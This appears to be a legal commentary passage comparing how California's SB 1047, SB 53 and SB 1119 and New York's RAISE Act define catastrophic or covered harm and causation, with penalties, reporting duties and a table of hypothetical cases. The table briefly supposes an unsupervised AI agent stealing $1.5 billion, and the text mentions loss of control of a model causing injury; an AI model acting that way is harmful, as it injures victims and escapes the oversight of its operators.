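SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. The committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk or create a duty of reasonable care.

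A large developer that breaks these rules can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the state does not have to show that anyone was hurt. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model that gives novices expert-level help with weapons, releasing such a model violates the law even if nobody misuses it. Without that promise, the release may be lawful. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

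A court would therefore seldom need to decide whether a model materially contributed to a disaster. The law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the question could come up if a developer failed to do so. Suppose terrorists kill 80 people with a chemical weapon after consulting a model, and the developer files no report because it considers the model's help trivial. The Attorney General might have to show that the help was material in order to collect a penalty of at most $1 million.

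The definition also leaves a gap in incident reporting. One type of reportable incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable. A literal reading therefore excludes disasters that nobody could have foreseen, which may be the kind the state would most want to hear about. Some of these would still be reportable under another type of incident, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A court might also fill the gap because the law says it should be construed liberally.

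SB 1047 protected employees who warned about smaller models but tied the protection to a harm that involved a covered model. SB 53 avoids this problem by defining "catastrophic risk" separately for its whistleblower rules, using the same causal words but referring to any foundation model. SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

SB 53 leaves other duties and remedies in place, so victims can still sue for negligence under the ordinary law of causation. The Legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make this an enforceable duty.

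### New York's first version

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes the RAISE Act as inspired by SB 1047, and the causal wording supports this. The bill the New York Legislature received in March 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's creation, use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by an AI model acting with limited human intervention.

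Unlike SB 1047, the bill had a rule for harm by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. This is much like the "significantly more difficult" test that California had dropped in June 2024, but worded in terms of how much easier the harm became for the attacker. The rule settles how to read "materially enabled" in favor of the significant-advantage reading, at least where a person commits the harm.

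The New York Legislature kept that rule in its first amended version but replaced it before passage. In the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, harm by a human actor counted only under three conditions:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
2. The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
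3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Suppose a model raises a group's chance of success in a chemical attack from 40 to 70 percent. This would probably meet the March rule, because the attack became substantially more likely. The model accounts for only 43 percent of such successes (30 of the 70 percentage points), so the result under the final rule would depend on whether a New York court treated but-for cause as part of the substantial-factor test. The state would also have to prove that the harm was foreseeable and preventable.

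"Probable consequence" might have been the hardest condition to meet. Even a reckless release is unlikely to lead to a mass-casualty attack in any given year, so reading "probable" as "more likely than not" would have excluded almost every case. A court would probably have looked for a realistic danger instead, but the text gave developers a good argument for the stricter reading.

The preventability condition is fair to developers in ordinary cases. A harm did not count if the attacker's request looked innocent and no sensible safeguard would have caught it. But the condition works badly for a very dangerous model that no safeguard can make safe. The only way to prevent misuse of such a model is to withhold it, and withholding may not count as an alternative design, a security measure or a safety protocol. If it does not, the harm would not be a critical harm, and the Act's ban on deployment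 would not apply to the kind of model for which it was most needed. A judge would probably have avoided this result by treating the decision to deploy as part of a safety protocol.

The drafters' reasons for the stricter rule can only be inferred from its wording. The rule resembles ordinary negligence and product liability law, and the drafters seem to have written it in response to the complaint that SB 1047 blamed developers for other people's crimes.

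The Act had no exclusion for public information or combined software, so this rule and the word "materially" had to exclude those cases. New York's first version had stricter penalties than SB 1047. A developer could owe up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even without any harm or imminent threat.

Summaries of the Act can mislead because some rely on earlier versions. Morgan Lewis includes harm from a model's "creation" and conduct with "limited human intervention", but before passage the Legislature had removed "creation" and changed the other phrase to "no meaningful human intervention". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes annual audits and employee protections as part of the original law, but the Legislature had removed those too.

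### New York adopts California's wording

Hochul wanted changes to the RAISE Act before she would sign it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislative leaders strengthened her proposal in negotiations. She then signed the original bill on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it in 2026.

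Her stated reason, in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism may have included the harm standard, but the quoted passage does not mention causation. New York probably changed "enable" to "contribute" because it was copying California's whole definition, not because anyone had decided that the new verb was better.

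Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original Act, due to take effect 90 days after it became law, may have been in force for a few days by then. The new text (New York Legislature, 2026) repeals that Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same causal wording, thresholds and exclusions as SB 53's. It drops the ban on deployment and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

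The three-part rule on human actors is also gone. The clause that remains from the original Act lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for an alleged harm. This is much weaker protection, because the clause doesn't say when that argument should succeed. The clause also matters little in a penalty case, since the state can penalize a missing report without alleging any harm.

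The word "factor" could matter more, because a developer might use it to blame an AI system's own unpredictable behavior. AB 316 limits that defense in California. The New York clause neither makes it valid nor rules it out.

New York could still develop its own reading of "materially contribute". The amended Act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services adopt rules, which could, for example, specify what counts as expert-level assistance. Cooley notes that California's law grants no similar power.

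The texts give different results in several cases. In every row of the table except the last, the risk is assumed to be foreseeable and the model's help substantial.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers follow a model's precise instructions and do $1.2 billion of damage to a power grid | Covered | Not covered, because people carried out the attack | Not covered, for the same reason |
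| A model guides novices through a biological attack that kills 200 people | Covered, on the sponsors' reading | Covered, unless a similar guide was public | Covered if reasonably preventable |
| A radiological device does $3 billion of damage but injures nobody | Covered only by the catch-all | Covered if the model gave expert-level help | Covered if reasonably preventable |
| An unsupervised agent steals $1.5 billion in one day | Covered | Covered | Covered |
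| A group uses a model to translate letters while planning a chemical attack that kills hundreds | Very probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

### "Proximately caused" in SB 1119

SB 1119, by Senator Padilla, concerns children's use of companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The Senate passed it 39–0, and the Assembly privacy committee took it up on 1 July 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill at that point defined "covered harm" as any of the following "proximately caused by the use of a companion chatbot": reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to a reasonable child, highly offensive invasions of privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

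Under this wording, injury to one child is enough, but the link has to satisfy the traditional test of proximate cause, which California courts use to limit responsibility for remote consequences. The physical, financial and psychological harms must also be foreseeable. SB 1047 set a much higher threshold for harm and used a newer, less certain causal phrase.

"Proximately caused" has much more case law behind it than "materially enabled", but it isn't simple to apply. California dropped the term from its standard jury instruction because it confused jurors, and it could confuse them again in chatbot cases, where the nearest cause may be the child's own act. A judge would probably tell jurors that it means a substantial factor in causing the harm, subject to the usual limits.

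The committee's analysis describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three girls after six months of planning, using ChatGPT to help draft a manifesto and structure the attack. Three injuries are far below the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Under SB 1119, the injuries could be covered harm if the chatbot's help proximately caused them, because the definition is not limited to harm to the user. But the bill's risk assessment concerns the likelihood of covered harm "occurring to users", so an operator might not have had to assess the danger to the victims.

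The consequences would be heavier than under SB 53. Operators would have to assess and mitigate risks to children, and notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk of covered harm. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, so a violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children who suffered "actual harm", or their parents, could also sue for damages. Several of the bill's rules, such as the duty to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, do not depend on covered harm.

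California had already tried a different standard for chatbots. AB 1064, which the Legislature passed in 2025, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, even if no injury followed. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products. This time he objected to a standard based on what a model could do, which he had not done in his veto message on SB 1047.

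That veto may help explain why SB 1119 defines harm by its cause, but the bill also builds on a ballot measure by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and the wording may come from there. SB 243, a companion-chatbot law that Newsom did sign in 2025, instead ties the harm to the company's breach of the law, much as SB 1047's penalty clause did. It lets a person sue over an injury suffered "as a result of a violation".
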